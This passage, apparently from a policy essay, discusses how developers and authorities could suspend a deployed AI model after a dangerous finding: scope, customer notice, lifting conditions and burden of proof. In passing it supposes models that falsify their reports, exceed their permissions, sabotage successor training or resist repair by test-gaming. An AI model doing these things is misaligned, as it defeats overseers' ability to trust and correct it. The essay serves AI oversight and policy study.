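In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The old promise was narrower than that criticism might suggest, because Anthropic had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. The promise probably would not have required Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June either, because the old policy listed hacking as a subject for further study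 and set no fixed threshold for it. Still, a company that has promised only to consider a pause has much less to explain than one that promised to remove a model under stated conditions, which would have to say why those conditions were not met.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a stronger duty, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary when they can no longer judge its risks acceptable. The code also requires them to define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A late finding can then show that the model has reached a higher level. The weakness is that each company defines its own levels and makes the first judgement about what is acceptable.

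### Deployment corrections and what came of them

Much of the thinking about how to carry out a suspension goes back to the "deployment corrections" framework that O'Brien and colleagues published in 2023. It divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult choices belong in preparation. Before anything goes wrong, a developer should decide which findings will trigger a restriction and who may order one. Its contracts should give it the right to restrict service, and it should help customers plan for an interruption.

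In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts, and users build agents that run for much longer than before. Some people use the agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal secrets about computer chips. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. It emails its customers, helps other safety-critical users switch to different systems, and informs the authorities. The limit stays in place for several months while the company identifies the attackers and adds protections.

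Companies have since adopted parts of this approach, though not necessarily from the paper. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to rehearse its response to severe jailbreaks, including restricting access in an emergency. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks from already deployed models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, it relies on an incident response plan in which staff investigate a problem's cause and scope and contain it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes faster targets that OpenAI set in August 2026 for activity inside the company. OpenAI's monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and teams should pause the affected work if a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary.

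Preparation for customers seems to have lagged behind, judging by how abruptly Fable 5's users lost it in June.

### Switching a model off

A suspension order should specify which versions, tools and users it covers. If a jailbreak works only when the model can run code, turning off code execution may be enough. If the problem is broader, the developer may have to suspend the app, the API, the copies that cloud partners run and any versions customers have fine-tuned.

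When testers find a bad propensity, the suspension should usually also cover the developer's own use. Employees often give a model more access than customers do, and a model that helps train its successors has unusual opportunities for sabotage. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had missed.

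An earlier model is the obvious replacement if it does not have the same flaw. By Anthropic's account, the model that handled requests blocked on Fable 5 could do everything in Amazon's report. The developer therefore has to run the original test on the replacement before moving everyone to it. The developer also has to keep an older version ready, with enough computing power to serve all its users. Some customers' software will still break because they designed it around the newer model. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files could do more damage than one that finishes, so agents in the middle of a task should be allowed to reach a safe stopping point unless the danger is in what they are doing.

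Users whose work depends on the model need to know when it will stop, what will replace it and when they will next hear from the developer. They also need to know whether its past work is suspect. If testers find that a model falsifies its reports, customers should recheck the earlier ones. For a propensity finding, it will often be worth delaying the suspension a few hours to give users notice. But when the finding is a jailbreak, attackers also learn from advance notice how long they have left to use it, so the developer should usually restrict the model and notify customers at the same time. The developer can describe the kind of danger without publishing the method.

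The developer should keep the exact weights, filters and background instructions, because testers cannot check a repair against a version that no longer exists. It should also stop any automatic deletion of relevant logs. The logs contain private conversations, so access to them needs separate limits. Preserving weights can conflict with security. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have deleted a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately from theft. Deletion may be right if thieves are close to getting the weights, but it makes the model's withdrawal permanent.

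Some users may need an exemption from the suspension, much as European regulators let countries keep critical medicines on sale. The developer should choose these users in advance, because nearly every customer will claim to be critical during an emergency. Companies already sort users this way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to organisations in a restricted programme and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Vetting users does little about a model that exceeds its permissions, so if that is the reason for the suspension, exempt users should get fewer tools and closer supervision.

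The suspension order needs an expiry date so that someone has to review the evidence again. For a first pause to check a simple jailbreak, a week is about right. If a retest confirms the danger, whoever ordered the suspension can renew it and publish the reasons. If the developer was slow to give testers access, the order should not lapse, because the developer would then benefit from the delay.

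### Stating what will end it

A suspension can end because the finding was wrong, because the developer has fixed the problem, or because the danger has shrunk for another reason, such as software makers repairing the flaws that a jailbreak helped attackers exploit. The order should specify what evidence would establish each of these. Otherwise the developer cannot tell what to work on, and officials can keep asking for more evidence.

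The right condition for lifting a suspension depends on the finding that led to it. If the finding was a propensity to misbehave, the condition can be a limit on the rate of misbehaviour. If an outside team runs 3,000 new, realistic scenarios without a failure, the true rate in such scenarios is probably below 0.1%. A rate is less useful for a jailbreak, because attackers can keep trying. A method that works only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. A better condition would be that skilled testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in, say, 200 hours of work.

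The tests also have to be new to the developer. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, warned after the Astra decision that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the problem's cause. He wanted evidence that the improvement "holds beyond those tests". Anthropic reported a 99% success rate for Fable 5's new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report, which was evidence of a repair but little evidence of how the classifier would handle other techniques.

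The hypothetical model from the cost calculation was 84% likely to be dangerous after two independent positive tests. Suppose the developer then attempts a repair, and such repairs work half the time. An ordinary test catches 80% of dangerous models, but it might catch only 20% if the developer has trained the model on that test.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Two positive tests, no repair | 84% |
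| Repair attempted, not yet tested | 42% |
| Repair attempted, then a clean result on a new test | 13% |
| Repair attempted, then a clean result on a test used in training | 38% |

With a threshold of 25%, a clean result justifies ending the suspension if it comes from a new test, but not if it comes from the familiar one.

OpenAI's work on its long-running model gives some reason for optimism about repairs. The company turned the failures it had observed into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. This is the company's own assessment, but it makes the relevant comparison between test results and later behaviour.

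Bringing the model back in stages can provide more evidence. If people normally use it 10 million times a day, restoring 1% of that traffic would allow 100,000 uses a day, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses would appear about ten times on the first day. This is a sensible way to check for flattery or minor disobedience, but a bad way to check whether a model still helps people build biological weapons, since a single failure could be too many.

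### Who has to prove what

One option is to keep the model off until the developer shows that it is safe. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied a similar rule inside the company. If staff could not show that a model was below a danger threshold, they had to treat it as above the threshold. The 2026 policy keeps the idea as a recommendation for the whole industry. It says developers should make "a strong argument" for safety and third parties should ideally judge it. This option puts the work on the people who know the model best and can repair it.

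A suspension can last indefinitely if nobody has agreed on what "safe" means. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes each, with 500 running at once, the trials would take six weeks and cover only the situations the testers had thought to test. No developer can show that nobody will ever find another jailbreak, but officials seem to have wanted roughly that from Anthropic in June.

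The same rule can also end a suspension too soon. The developer chooses much of the evidence and loses money every day the suspension lasts, so it has a strong reason to present the first encouraging result as proof. Officials without their own testers may be unable to challenge that claim.

The alternative is to restore the model unless the authority shows that it is still dangerous. This protects the developer from an official who dislikes the developer or won't admit a mistake, but it can also bring a dangerous model back by default. If a retest takes a week and the developer can produce a slightly altered version every day, the authority will never have tested the latest one. The rule also doesn't guarantee a quick end to a false alarm, because if the authority can keep relying on the original test, it may renew the suspension repeatedly without checking whether the repair worked.

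The burden of proof should shift as the evidence develops. The authority should have to justify the first pause, then either confirm the finding with an independent retest or lift the order. Once the authority has confirmed the danger, the developer should have to show that it has fixed that problem to the standard in the order. An outside team should run the final test. If the model passes, the authority should restore it, and anyone who wants it kept suspended because of a different danger should have to produce new evidence. The courts divided the burden similarly in the heptachlor and chlordane case, although there the manufacturer had to defend the product as a whole.

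When a developer suspends its own model, outsiders may be unable to hold it to any standard. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decisions on deployment. The board and an outside trust must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. That is a useful check, but the company's own staff still write the report. Barez asked for independent oversight of OpenAI's decision on Astra, and the case for such oversight is even stronger when a company with impatient customers is deciding whether to switch a model back on.

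A voluntary suspension can also become a withdrawal without anyone deciding it, because the developer moves on to newer models. After holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI turned to making later, more capable models safer. That can be a good use of researchers' time, but the developer should still run the failed test on the successor, which may have the same flaw.

### What remains possible for open weights

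Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, but many people use such models through hosting companies, which can stop offering them. The developer can also ask sharing platforms such as Hugging Face to remove their copies. The largest models need expensive hardware that most people rent, so cloud providers could refuse to run a particular model if they could identify it. O'Brien and colleagues discuss computing power as a second point of control in an appendix to their framework. These measures would mostly stop casual users, because a determined attacker who already has the weights and suitable computers could keep running the model.

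Publishing a repaired version of an open model helps more when the flaw harms the model's users than when it helps them harm others. Users of a model that tends to delete their files have good reason to switch to a version that doesn't, but if a model gives good advice on making a weapon, the people who want that advice will keep the old version.

For a dangerous capability, the remaining option is to defend against the attacks it enables. Testers who find that an open model can exploit a particular software flaw should tell the software's maker before the public, so that the maker has time to prepare a fix. If the danger is biological, they should tell health authorities and the companies that make DNA to order, which can watch for suspicious requests. Announcing the finding immediately would warn more people, but it would also tell attackers which model to download, and nobody could switch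 off the downloaded copies.
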